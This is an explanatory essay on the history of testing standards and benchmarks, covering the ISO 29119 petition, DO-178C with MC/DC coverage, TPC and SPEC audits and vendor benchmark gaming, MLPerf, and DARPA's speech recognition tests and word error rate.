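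The school particularly values *exploratory testing*, in which a tester designs tests while running them and uses each result to decide what to try next. The current edition of Part 2 of ISO's standard defines it and is meant to support both scripted and unscripted tests. Bolton raised a more basic objection in DevelopSense's *Frequently-Asked Questions About the 29119 Controversy*. He argued that standards suit screws and phone chargers because these have to fit other things and people can measure whether they do. A description of a process is only a model of the work, and in his view a model built around documents marginalizes the tester's skill. Bolton accepted existing standards for avionics and medical devices, and called many of them concise and well written.

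This view makes it harder for outsiders to check testers' work. A manager can't easily tell a tester who skipped the test plan for a good reason from one who couldn't be bothered. Bolton answered that testers are responsible for making their work credible and open to scrutiny. That is reasonable to ask of a good tester, but an outsider can't check it the way they can check for a document.

### The 2014 petition

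In August 2014 the tester James Christie attacked ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 at a conference in New York, and the International Society for Software Testing, a context-driven group, started a petition to stop the standard. Reid published a reply on 8 September. Andrew Banks, who sat on the British committee that contributed to Working Group 26, answered the critics in *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 Faces Objections*.

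The petitioners' main procedural complaint was that the standard lacked consensus. Bach recalled a management class in which the rest of the group got tired of arguing with him and declared a consensus without him. He argued that ISO had done the same to the context-driven school, although the school's members spoke at all the major conferences and he had debated Reid in public several times. Christie pointed out that ISO itself defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" from any important part of the interests concerned.

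ISO's full definition adds that consensus need not mean unanimity. National bodies, not testers, vote on a draft, and at least 75% of those voting must approve it (ISO, 2025). Banks suggested that the objectors should have sought changes through their national bodies. Bolton replied that such a process favours people with determination and money, and that it was up to ISO to show that the standard was relevant.

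Banks was right that a route existed, and Bolton conceded that some opponents had been busy fighting certification schemes instead. But a national body's vote is poor evidence of what testers in that country do or believe. ISO could follow its own rules and still publish a standard that a large part of the field rejected. Bach's position had a similar weakness, since he wrote that his school did not need consensus with the other schools.

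The most practical objection concerned paperwork. Christie, quoted in InfoQ's *Reaction to Proposed Software Testing Standard*, said the standard demanded heavy documentation in advance, most of which would be wasted. Matthew Heusser, who had bought the first three parts of the standard, described in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love ISO 29119* how he expected a company to use them. The company would give the job to someone junior, who would match its existing work to the standard's terms and add any missing documents. The company would then bring in a consultant to make sure the paperwork looked right.

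Banks could not understand the complaint, because any formal testing needs a specification, test cases and recorded results. Those needs do justify some of the documents, but only a few of the 16 kinds. Nobody on either side appears to have measured how much time the standard took or whether teams that used it missed fewer faults. In *A storm about testing* (2014), the technology analyst firm Bloor argued that testing needed more rigour, but that the protesters probably needed a standard least because they already worked professionally. If so, the critics may have been right about their own projects but wrong about weaker teams, though a weak team could produce all the documents and still test badly.

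Some of the critics' opponents agreed with them about the price. Heusser paid $331 for the three parts, under a licence that forbade sharing them, and his name was printed on every page. Professional Tester, a trade magazine, called the petitioners "book burners" who wanted no standards at all, but it also condemned "extortionate prices" and pointed out that the group behind BS 7925-2 had put a late draft online for free in 2001. Banks agreed that the complaint was fair and said he would like more standards to be free, but noted that other standards cost money too.

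ISO says that charging for standards lets it develop them in an impartial environment. Biometric Update's *International age assurance standard to be open, free of charge* reports that ISO waived the fee for its age assurance standard after the European Commission and others asked it to. ISO 29119 still carries a fee, and DIN, Germany's standards body, lists Part 2 from €233.60 (*ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2*, 2021). The fee matters more for a proposed norm than for an ordinary book, because testers can't expect each other to follow rules that most of them haven't read.

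### Who stood to gain

The petition also described big business as driving the standards movement. Reid replied that seven editors did most of the work, and that six of them came from a government department, a charity, a university and three testing consultancies, none of them large, while the seventh was semi-retired. He added that the standard had no link to the ISTQB certification scheme.

Bolton checked these claims for DevelopSense. The editor from the charity had until very recently worked for Mindtree, which sold consulting related to the standard. Another was listed under a university, but his only affiliation on LinkedIn was a testing consultancy. Reid left himself out of his count, and his own firm offered to help companies switch to 29119. According to Bolton, six of the nine core members had ties to consultancies.

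The evidence weakened Reid's claim about certification. He was a past president of the ISTQB, and most of the editors had some connection to it, though some were connected only through employers that ran its courses. A reader of Bolton's post then found that one of the editors, Anne Mette Hass, had said 29119 "is based on the ISTQB syllabi". This contradicts Reid, at least about the content, but does not show that the two organisations had any formal arrangement.

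These ties gave the group a financial interest in the standard, and Reid should have disclosed them more fully. But they don't show that the standard was bad, since people who know enough about testing to write one usually earn their living from it. The critics also earned their living from testing. Bach and Bolton taught a rival approach called Rapid Software Testing, and Banks accused the opponents of protecting "vested interests". Bolton admitted that 29119 could be a "gold mine" for him, because he could sell companies a cheaper way to satisfy it.

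### Would dissenters face legal trouble?

Kaner argued on the website Context-Driven Testing that a recognised standard makes it easier for a judge or regulator to decide that its method is the professionally correct one and that other methods are improper. A context-driven tester whose product failed might then have to explain why they had ignored an international standard. Kaner had seen how a standard can influence government when he sat on a federal committee that wrote technical guidelines for American voting systems. An IEEE standard he had worked on guided much of what the committee did.

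Reid (2013) had already answered part of this in the slides *ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 The New International Software Testing Standards*, writing that standards are not compulsory "unless mandated by an individual or an organization". Banks noted that the older standards had existed for years without becoming mandatory, and that testers were accountable for what they signed off whether or not a standard existed.

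Critics were worried about the exception in Reid's slides. Christie expected customers to write 29119 into contracts, so that companies would have to comply to win the work. Bolton added that a regulation can make a voluntary standard mandatory by referring to it. ISO warns on the cover of the 2020 draft of Part 3 that drafts may become standards "to which reference may be made in national regulations".

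So the mechanism is real, but the critics had little evidence that it would operate here. Kaner's post cites no court ruling of the kind he feared. One reader of Bolton's FAQ said that in 16 years no auditor had ever asked about any of the earlier standards. Bolton suggested that the reader might not have worked in banking, government or drugs, where standards matter more. He also said the petition was partly meant to create a record that a tester facing a lawyer could use to show that "international agreement" did not exist.

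### What became of the standard

The petition did not stop 29119, and Bolton had not expected it to. ISO published Part 4, on techniques for designing tests, in 2015 and Part 5, on a way of automating tests with keywords, in 2016. It revised the first four parts in 2021 and 2022. Some people were clearly trying to apply the standard, and the committee responded to their confusion over "test conditions", a central term in Part 2, by replacing it. The committee also dropped a concept from Part 1 that it considered too complex.

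It is much less clear how many people use the standard. The proposal to revise Part 2, BSI's *ISO/IEC/IEEE NP 29119-2 Software and systems engineering*, describes it as "widely used in industry" but gives no figures, and it came from the group that maintains it. The closest survey evidence concerns requirements engineering, the neighbouring job of working out what software should do. *A Study about the Knowledge and Use of Requirements Engineering Standards* (Franch, Glinz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 90 practitioners. About 47% of those working as requirements engineers or business analysts did not know the core international standard for their job. Those who used standards had mostly chosen to, rather than being required to by an employer, customer or regulator.

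The survey was small and did not cover testers, so it doesn't show how widely 29119 is used. But if testing is similar, most testers neither adopted the standard nor faced pressure to, and both sides in 2014 overestimated its likely influence.

Committee work on the series continues. arc42, a reference site for software architects, lists a 2020 technical report on testing AI systems as an addition, and ANSI's *ISO IEC ITU coordination* (2026) includes a July 2026 proposal for a Part 16. In Britain, BSI disbanded its software testing committee in April 2025 and passed its work to the parent committee, according to BSI's *IST/15/-/26*. The growth of the series shows that a committee is active, but it doesn't show whether testers follow the standards.

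### DO-178 and the aircraft regulator

DO-178 is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, a private US non-profit, published the first version in the early 1980s and the current one, DO-178C, in 2011. RTCA's committees include aircraft makers, their suppliers and regulators. EUROCAE, a European body, publishes the same text under another name.

American law requires a manufacturer to show that a new type of aircraft is safe before selling it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether the manufacturer has done so. DO-178C is not itself a law, but in a circular the FAA accepts it as one way to show that the aircraft's software meets FAA rules. A company could propose a different method, but it would have to persuade the FAA that the method was just as good, and following DO-178C is usually easier.

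The work required depends on what would happen if the software failed. Engineers assign each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. DO-178C has 71 objectives for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. This partly meets the context-driven demand that testing fit the project, but the committee decided in advance which differences between projects count.

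Testers must base their tests on the requirements, the written description of what the software should do. They then measure *coverage*, or how much of the code those tests ran. At Level C the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds the strictest rule, *modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC.

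### Four tests instead of eight

A *condition* is a single true-or-false item, and a *decision* is the whole expression built from conditions. Under MC/DC, testers must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. In the simplest form of the rule, they do this with a pair of tests in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it.

The expression "A and (B or C)" could control an aircraft's thrust reversers, which help it slow down after landing but would be dangerous in the air. A means the pilot has asked for reverse thrust, B that the left wheel is on the ground, and C that the right wheel is. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

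| Test | A: pilot asks | B: left wheel down | C: right wheel down | Reversers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so they isolate the pilot's request. Tests 1 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C. In general, a decision with *n* separate conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

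MC/DC can catch mistakes that the Level B rule lets through. Suppose the programmer types "and" in place of "or", so that the reversers need both wheels on the ground. A tester could satisfy Level B with two tests, one with everything true and one with everything false, and the faulty program would pass both. Under MC/DC the tester must also try the case where A and C are true and B is false. The reversers should open in this case but don't, which reveals the fault.

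MC/DC still leaves half the combinations in this example untested. If the programmer had written the expression so that the reversers opened when exactly one wheel was down, all four tests in the table would pass, but the reversers would stay shut in an ordinary landing with both wheels on the ground. A tester working from the requirements would almost certainly try an ordinary landing, which is a good reason to write tests from the requirements and use coverage only to find gaps.

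### Does the rule find more faults?

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) evaluated MC/DC on the software that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. They first tested whether the software did what it was supposed to do, then added tests until they satisfied MC/DC. The added tests were expensive, but they found important errors that the first set had missed. The study covered only one program and did not compare the added tests with an equal number chosen some other way, so more testing of almost any kind might have found errors too.

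In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation* (2015), Gay, Staats and colleagues later made that comparison and got less encouraging results. They had software generate tests to satisfy MC/DC and other coverage rules on seven example systems, and random test sets of the same size often found as many faults or more. Coverage was more useful as a supplement to random testing. When they started with random tests and kept a subset that achieved coverage, they found up to 13.5% more faults than with tests generated for coverage.

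The result applies most directly to testers who use a tool to reach the coverage figure, which is not how DO-178C is supposed to work. But the danger is real, because a test set can reach 100% coverage and still be bad at finding faults.

The score also depends on how the programmer arranges the code, as Rajan, Whalen and Heimdahl (2008) showed in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on MC/DC Test Adequacy Coverage*. Suppose the programmer splits the thrust-reverser expression into two lines. The first works out whether either wheel is down, and the second combines the answer with the pilot's request. The program behaves as before, but three tests now satisfy MC/DC: tests 1 and 3 from the table, and a new one in which only C is true. In that test the pilot hasn't asked for reverse thrust, so the reversers stay shut whatever the right wheel does. If "or C" were a mistake and only the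 left wheel should count, test 4 would expose it, but these three tests would not.

Coverage rules also cannot correct a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, flight-control software was largely doing what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

The evidence therefore supports using MC/DC to find gaps in a set of tests, but gives much weaker support for treating a passing set as good. Aircraft makers follow the rule anyway because the FAA expects it for the most critical software.

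### Why one standard took hold

Some of the complaints about 29119 also apply to DO-178C. RTCA charges for the standard, a Level A project generates an enormous amount of paperwork, and consultants sell training and advice on compliance. Cost, paperwork and commercial gain therefore can't by themselves explain why testers rejected 29119.

Two differences probably made DO-178C easier to accept than 29119. RTCA's members wrote for one industry, whose companies build similar products and agree that they must prevent crashes, while Working Group 26 wrote for any organisation testing any software, including teams whose worst failure would only annoy a customer. Aircraft makers and their suppliers also helped to write the rules they would have to follow, whereas the context-driven testers saw 29119 as the work of a rival faction.

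But the FAA could already keep aircraft off the market when RTCA first wrote about software, so the industry had a strong reason to agree on a method the agency would accept. Nobody can know how many companies would have followed DO-178C without that pressure. The disagreement between the petitioners and the committee also does not show that testers need a regulator before they can share a standard. Makers of computers and database software had no such regulator when they agreed to let outsiders audit their performance results.

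## Database and processor benchmarks: rivals agree to be audited

In the early 1980s banks, grocers and petrol stations began letting clerks and customers update their central databases directly. A withdrawal from a cash machine is one such update, or *transaction*, and a bank buying a computer wanted to know how many transactions it could process per second. Vendors quoted figures, but each defined a transaction differently. By the middle of the decade many of them used TP1, a test that IBM had developed. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) recounts that TP1 simulated cash machines without the network or the users, which inflated the scores. Nobody supervised how vendors ran the test, and journalists and customers put little trust in the results.

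### A professor names the products

David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and two colleagues had already tried an outside test. In 1983 they published the Wisconsin Benchmark, a set of 32 database queries, with results for several named commercial products. Oracle's product was very slow. In *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), DeWitt recalls that Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, phoned the head of the department and said, "You have to fire this guy," but the university kept him on.

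DeWitt came to think naming the products was the main reason the test caught on. Vendors had to respond with their own figures and then improve their software, and the large differences of 1983 gradually disappeared. His group was more cautious with its next two tests, which each covered a single system, and vendors ignored them. DeWitt concludes in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that "in retrospect, being gun shy was a mistake."

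Vendors also responded by changing their licences. A *DeWitt clause* forbids customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. According to DeWitt and Levine's *Not just correct, but correct and fast*, every database vendor except IBM added one. A vendor could reasonably worry that a clumsy tester would make a good product look slow, but the clause also let it block results from competent testers. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for database benchmarking* (2021) describes how academics began comparing systems under anonymous names like "DBMS-X".

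Databricks, a data company, also had a DeWitt clause. It dropped the clause in 2021, after publishing an excellent result for its own product and a poor one for its rival Snowflake. In its place, Databricks proposed a reciprocal term requiring anyone who publishes results for a vendor's product to let that vendor publish results for theirs. Snowflake soon replied that anyone could check its performance for about $300, and by that November its terms had no DeWitt clause, according to Small Datum (2021). Many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests, according to Dicken in *Transparency in benchmarking*. Dicken's employer, PlanetScale, once did so too.

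### The debit-credit test

Jim Gray, a database researcher at Tandem Computers, thought the Wisconsin group had measured the wrong thing, because its queries looked nothing like a bank's daily work. *A Measure of Transaction Processing Power* set out his alternative under the pseudonym Anon Et Al (1985), and the trade magazine *Datamation* published a condensed version on 1 April 1985. Gray wrote most of the paper but credited two dozen people, many of them employees of competing vendors. He later explained in *Digital Review* that the pseudonym saved him from having to get five companies' lawyers to agree.

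The test, DebitCredit, imitates a deposit or withdrawal at a bank counter. The system reads a message from the teller's terminal, updates the customer's account, adds a line to a history file, updates the records for the teller and the branch, and replies. A system's score is the highest number of transactions per second (TPS) it can handle while responding to 95% of them within one second. The database has to grow with the score, so a vendor can't get a high score by shrinking the database until it fits in fast memory. A score of 10 TPS requires a million accounts, and a score of 100 TPS requires 10 million.

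Vendors also had to report a price, which was the cost of hardware, software and maintenance over five years, divided by the TPS. The idea came from a bank that wanted a system for 100 TPS in 1973. One company bid $5 million and another $25 million, or $50,000 and $250,000 per TPS. Anon Et Al gave results for five real systems under invented names. The last column here multiplies the other two.

| System | TPS | Cost per TPS | Five-year cost |
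|---|---|---|---|
| Lean and Mean | 400 | $40,000 | $16 million |
| Fast | 100 | $60,000 | $6 million |
| Good | 50 | $80,000 | $4 million |
| Common | 15 | $150,000 | $2.25 million |
| Funny | 1 | $400,000 | $0.4 million |

The cheapest system to buy was by far the worst value. Lean and Mean won on both speed and value, but it kept no log of its transactions, and Anon Et Al estimated that an expert would need six months to get the test running on it. They admitted that their measure rewarded simple systems over useful ones. They also reported that customers typically paid three to five times as much per transaction as the vendors' figures implied.

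Contrary to what DeWitt's experience would suggest, hiding the names did not weaken the paper's effect, probably because each vendor could recognise its own system and see how far behind it was. But publishing a test that nobody enforced did not stop vendors from exaggerating. Shanley writes that from 1985 to 1988 they continued to advertise DebitCredit scores after deleting whichever requirements slowed their systems down.

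### Eight companies form a council

This hurt honest vendors too, because their competitors' claims made buyers distrust everyone's. On 10 August 1988 Omri Serlin, an industry analyst, persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC). Its first benchmark, TPC-A, came out in November 1989. It was a version of DebitCredit that was stricter in most ways. It included the terminals in the price and specifically tested whether the system kept its data intact, but it relaxed the speed requirement to 90% of transactions within two seconds. Each result needed a public Full Disclosure Report. For a later test, TPC-C, this report had to contain everything needed to reproduce the result (Raab, *TPC-C*).

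Rivals read these reports closely and began complaining at once, but the council had no procedure for handling complaints, so it spent 1990 and 1991 creating one. Under the current policy manual (TPC, 2024), a member company that doubts a result writes to the company that published it, which has seven days to reply. If the reply doesn't settle the matter, a board of seven people from member companies hears both sides and makes a recommendation, and the full council votes. A result fails if its violations changed the speed or the price-performance figure by more than 2%. Some faults, such as a defective audit, are enough regardless of their effect on those figures. The council removes a failed result from its list, and the company must stop using it in advertisements. The review continues even if the company withdraws the result early.

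The board's members may vote on cases that involve their own employers, which would be unacceptable in a court. The review is also short. TPC's *Disclosure Requirements* allowed sixty days for TPC-D, a 1990s test of complex queries. After the review closes, members can raise new objections only about price, availability, fraud or serious violations. The manual's reason is that results soon lose their commercial relevance, so effort is better spent on recent ones.

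Even so, this is much better enforcement than clinical trials had, because database companies are willing to pay engineers to find flaws in competitors' reports. The COMPare volunteers had to spend hours on each paper to find a switched outcome, and some editors did not welcome their findings.

### Benchmark specials

In April 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option called "discrete transactions" to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. If so, the option was a *benchmark special*, a feature that a vendor builds to score well on the test and ordinary customers have no use for. Oracle replied that it had obeyed the written rules. It had a point, because the rules required commercially available software and did not mention specials.

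That September, the council banned any product, technology or pricing whose main purpose is to improve TPC results "without any corresponding applicability to real-world applications and environments". The council never ruled on Oracle's option. Oracle chose not to test the option against the new rule and had withdrawn all its TPC-A results by October 1994, but the company stayed in the council.

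The rule requires a judgement about purpose, which can be difficult. Sybase, another vendor, took a large lead in the debit-credit tests by using *stored procedures*, which let the whole transaction run inside the database and cut four message exchanges to one. Sybase surely noticed that this raised its scores. But customers could use the feature in their own programs, and competitors copied it, so the contest made everybody's databases faster.

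The scandal also led the council to require independent audits, which it had previously only recommended. From late 1993, a council-certified auditor had to approve each result before the company could submit or publicise it. A successful challenge could remove a false result from the list, but by then its sponsor might have been advertising it for weeks. These auditors check results against an exact specification, which makes their job easier than auditing an AI developer.

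Audits can't make a score realistic, however. The best TPC-A result rose about 112-fold, from 33 to 3,692 transactions per second. Shanley, who wrote on the council's behalf, concedes that real systems did not improve that much, and attributes part of the rise to vendors learning how to score well on the test. DeWitt and Levine add that most vendors focused so heavily on these simple transactions that they neglected complex queries for a decade and let Teradata dominate the market for very large data warehouses.

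### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), also founded in 1988, runs a similar system for processors. It gives testers the source code of a set of programs, which they translate into machine instructions with a compiler. Member companies review the submissions themselves instead of sending in an outside auditor. In a March 2026 result (SPEC, 2026), the server maker xFusion tested its own machine and ran each program three times. One program took 300, 301 and 300 seconds. With repeated runs this close, disputes are more likely to concern what the compiler is allowed to do to the program before it runs.

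In February 2024 SPEC in effect invalidated more than 2,600 published results by attaching a note to them. Most came from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*. Intel's compiler had been transforming one program, which converts documents from the XML format, in a way that relied on "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". The note, quoted in Neowin's *Intel again accused of faking true CPU performance*, says the transformation has "narrow applicability". SPEC also stopped publishing results from that version of the compiler.

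The trick may have raised the overall score by about 9% on SPEC's speed test and 4% on its throughput test, according to figures from the website Phoronix cited in Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD*. Each overall score is the geometric mean of ten programs' scores (the tenth root of their product). If the whole gain came from the XML program, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast in the speed test (1.09¹⁰). Buyers who ran other kinds of software would not have gotten this speedup.

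Thirty-six years after its founding, SPEC was willing to embarrass one of the industry's largest companies. This is good evidence that breaking the norm still has consequences. However, the optimisation had passed review more than 2,600 times, which is less reassuring. Many of the processors dated from 2022 and 2023, so some customers had probably already bought them.

### MLPerf

In 2018 engineers and academics from technology companies and universities started MLPerf, which applies the same approach to machine-learning hardware. Its tests time how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, or how fast it runs a trained model. In the *closed division* everyone must use an equivalent model, so that differences in score come from the hardware and the software that drives it. In the *open division* a company can change the model, which lets it demonstrate a new idea but makes its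 score hard to compare with others.

MLPerf publishes results only after the companies that submitted them have reviewed one another's code and logs. This is stricter than the TPC's process, which lets a company advertise a result while it is still under review.

A newcomer needs considerable resources to take part. A paper that TPC (2025) summarises reports that the chip maker AMD spent a year on its effort to publish competitive results, and describes a "high barrier to entry" for new organisations. AMD thought the work worthwhile, partly because customers ask for such figures when they invite bids. The paper's lead author, Miro Hodak, works for AMD and has co-chaired the working group for MLPerf's inference tests since 2023, so he helps to run a test in which his employer competes.

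### Who writes the tests, and who can pay

That arrangement is normal in all three organisations, and it is defensible because vendors know the most about their machines and can spot one another's tricks. But a rival has no reason to object to a rule that makes every vendor's results look better. The early TPC-C rules counted terminals in the price, and every vendor quoted the cheapest terminal on the market. In 1995 the council removed terminals from the calculation. Raab says this focused the price on more important components, which is a sensible reason, but the change also made every system look cheaper. Members could likewise accept auditors for their own tests while using DeWitt clauses to stop customers from publishing test results.

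Until TPC-E in 2007, vendors also wrote their own programs to carry out the council's tests, and nobody outside the membership could run an official test, as IT Jungle (2007) reported. Running a TPC benchmark cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions, so a small firm with a fast database might not be able to afford it. A manager at Sequent, a computer maker, told Tech Monitor's sister publication that the company had to take part, though he doubted that the ratings were a good guide to performance on real workloads.

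Participation in the council has shrunk. An early TPC slide puts its membership at 40 to 45 companies. By 2008 the TPC had 25 members, and members and non-members together published about 55 results a year. In December 2015 it had 22 full members, according to The Register's *Here at last* (2015). Some of the decline is due to mergers. Compaq bought Tandem, Gray's old employer, and Hewlett-Packard then bought Compaq. The council also retired TPC-A in 1995 because its transaction was so simple that it was too easy to build specials for.

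The tests are still in use, though much of the official competition has ended. HammerDB, a free program that began as one engineer's personal project in 2003, runs workloads modelled on the TPC's, and companies and universities use it widely without paying for an audit. The TPC has sponsored it since 2018. The TPC's fair-use rules require anyone who publishes scores from such a derived test to state that they are not comparable with official results.

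The council is now writing a benchmark for generative AI that will measure how many tokens (pieces of text) a system processes per second for each dollar it costs. Gray's bank used a similar ratio in 1973. The five people who described the plan in 2025 work for Intel, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Red Hat, all of which sell products that the benchmark could rank.

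## Speech recognition: how a funder's shared test created a research culture

Computer vendors accepted audited tests because customers had stopped believing their figures. Researchers in speech recognition, the conversion of spoken words into text, had lost the trust of their funders, and one funder got them to accept a common test. From 1987, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research with military uses, had its contractors run their systems on the same recordings and report their errors in a similar way. Much of AI research later copied this arrangement.

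### Pierce's complaint

John Pierce was an engineer and senior executive at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. In 1966 a committee he led advised the US government on machine translation and urged it to spend its money "hardheadedly toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". He was much ruder in a letter he wrote alone to an acoustics journal in 1969, titled "Whither Speech Recognition?". He compared speech recognition's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and accused its researchers of using glamour and deceit to get money.

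The letter also made a technical argument, which Furui (2015) summarises in a Japanese article also called *Whither Speech Recognition?*. People hear much less of a conversation than they think, and fill in the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner with fluent English cannot. Pierce concluded that a general-purpose recogniser would need something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also described researchers' work as "an experience, not an experiment", because he thought they learned nothing definite from the elaborate systems they built.

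According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its own research on speech recognition for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it. The linguist Mark Liberman also blames Pierce for a longer gap, from 1975 to 1986, when American researchers got no funding for speech recognition or machine translation. This explanation is a little too simple. Pierce clearly hadn't persuaded everyone, because DARPA began a large five-year programme on understanding speech in 1971, two years after the letter.

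### The common task

Liberman credits the revival to Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA. Wayne answered the charge of deceit by having a neutral body measure the results. In this approach, now called the *common task method*, the funder and the researchers agree on a task and publish a plan for testing it. Every group gets the same recordings to train its system, and more to practise on. The neutral body holds back another set until the test. The scoring software is public, so a group can't choose a flattering way to count its mistakes.

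The withheld data matter most because a system that has already processed the test recordings may do well by memorising them. Testing it on new recordings shows whether what it has learned also works on other speech.

Wayne probably deserves less of the credit than Liberman gives him. Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, names Commander Allen Sears as manager of a speech programme that already had researchers at nine organisations. Sears told them to build on one another's successful work instead of duplicating it, and put David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards in charge of measuring performance. The bureau, a government measurement laboratory, became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. A draft on testing dated from December 1985, and Pallett discussed an annotated version with five of the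 research groups the following summer, so the people who would take the test had an early say in it.

In a 1985 paper on assessing speech recognisers, Pallett wrote that no test could yet fully characterise a system. He thought that well-documented tests on widely available recordings could still provide useful comparisons and, to a limited extent, help predict performance. Outsiders could learn very little from poorly documented tests on private recordings.

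In *Criteria in the design of experiments for speech recognition performance assessment*, Kingham (1989) observed that every manufacturer claimed at least 98% accuracy and few described their test conditions. In practice, products got above 95% only with a very small vocabulary of dissimilar words, ideal surroundings and consistent speakers.

### The test of March 1987

Only Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) and BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, took part in the first round. They used the Resource Management corpus, in which volunteers read out questions and commands about naval ships. BBN had written the sentences, which used about 1,000 different words, and Texas Instruments had recorded them.

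Pallett (1987) describes the arrangements in *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*. NBS had planned to use 1,200 test recordings for each type of system, but the systems were so slow that everyone agreed on 100. NBS chose ten speakers with ten sentences each for systems meant to understand anybody, and four speakers with 25 sentences each for systems that had to learn a particular person's voice beforehand. It sent out the recordings in the last week of February. The groups ran each sentence through their systems twice, with and without a *grammar*, a set of rules that limits which words can follow which. They were not supposed to tune their systems on the test sentences.

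Three people also visited both laboratories to read 30 sentences each into a microphone. Two of them were meant to wait for the system to recognise each sentence before reading the next. The systems processed only three to five sentences in half an hour, so the visitors recorded the rest for later processing.

Although the recordings were new to the developers, both groups already had the text of every sentence in the corpus, and in some cases they had fitted their grammars to that text, including the test sentences. This is *contamination*, the presence of test items in the material used to build a system. The rule against tuning also had broad exceptions that let developers reuse the test sentences to compare grammars or algorithms. Pallett recognised that such extensive reuse amounted to training on the test.

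Each group was also free to use its own scoring software. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words, though the official word list treated it as one, and CMU's output contained labels like "CITRUS-1" for a particular pronunciation of "citrus". A scoring program would count these as mistakes unless somebody had adapted it.

The tests improved quickly. By October 1987 NBS had compared the scoring programs from several laboratories and written a standard one. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes the June 1988 round, which had 300 sentences and one required grammar. A month earlier, researchers from several groups met to agree on training data. They realised that 8 of the 12 test speakers also appeared in recordings that developers might train on, so they defined a standard training set of 72 other speakers. NBS also kept much of the corpus unreleased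 for future tests.

Pallett acknowledged that NBS had typically taken the first 25 sentences on each speaker's tape, although an earlier paper had called the selection random. Those sentences may have been too easy, because people tend to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually later.

The first tests were also too small to separate good systems reliably. The 100 sentences for speaker-independent systems contained 836 words. A system that gets 5% of words wrong on average would make about 42 mistakes on such a test, but chance alone could easily put the count anywhere from 30 to 54, or roughly 3.5% to 6.5%. The real uncertainty was larger, because a system that handles one person's accent poorly will make many mistakes on that person's sentences.

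### How to count the mistakes

The standard measure is the *word error rate* (WER). A scorer compares the system's output with a correct transcript, called the reference, and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions (*S*), where the system puts one word in place of another; deletions (*D*), where it leaves a word out; and insertions (*I*), where it adds one. If the reference has *N* words, then

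WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

In this invented example, somebody says "Show me all ships in the Bering Strait" and the system transcribes it as "Show all ship in the Bering Strait now".

| Reference | Output | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| show | show | |
| me | | deletion |
| all | all | |
| ships | ship | substitution |
| in | in | |
| the | the | |
| Bering | Bering | |
| Strait | Strait | |
| | now | insertion |

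The system made three mistakes against a reference of eight words, so the WER is 3/8, or 37.5%. It got six of the eight words right, which a vendor could truthfully advertise as 75% correct, but that figure leaves out the extra "now". Counting insertions makes sense because otherwise a system could score well while producing so many extra words that it was useless.

The NBS program determined which words to compare by searching for the alignment with the lowest total penalty. A correct word had no penalty, a deletion had the same penalty as an insertion, and the two together had a higher penalty than a substitution. Matching words by position would have turned one mistake into several, because the missing "me" shifted the rest of the sentence.

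This works well for good systems but can understate the errors of bad ones, because the program finds accidental matches and minimises the number of errors it counts. Pallett reports simulations by a researcher named Hunt that compared the program's counts with the true ones. For a good recogniser they were nearly identical. In the worst case, the system had correctly recognised 19% of the words, deleted 26.9% and inserted as many extra words as the reference contained. The program estimated deletions at 0.16% and insertions at 73.2%. These figures imply a true WER of about 181% and a measured one of about 154%. (The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on insertions.) The program's estimate of the percentage of correct words was almost right, and Hunt suggested relying on that instead.

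Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, later improved the alignment by taking into account how similar words sound. But WER still treats all words as equally important, which is a more basic weakness. Hearing "ship" for "ships" counts the same as hearing the wrong strait, though only the second error would give a naval commander the wrong location. McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005), in *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, looked for measures better suited to practical applications among the methods used to judge search engines.

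### Why researchers stopped complaining

The tests were unpopular at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought that no amount of measurement would make speech recognition work, any more than it would turn water into gasoline. Researchers resented being told exactly what to do and then tested again and again, and one complained that it was like "being in first grade again".

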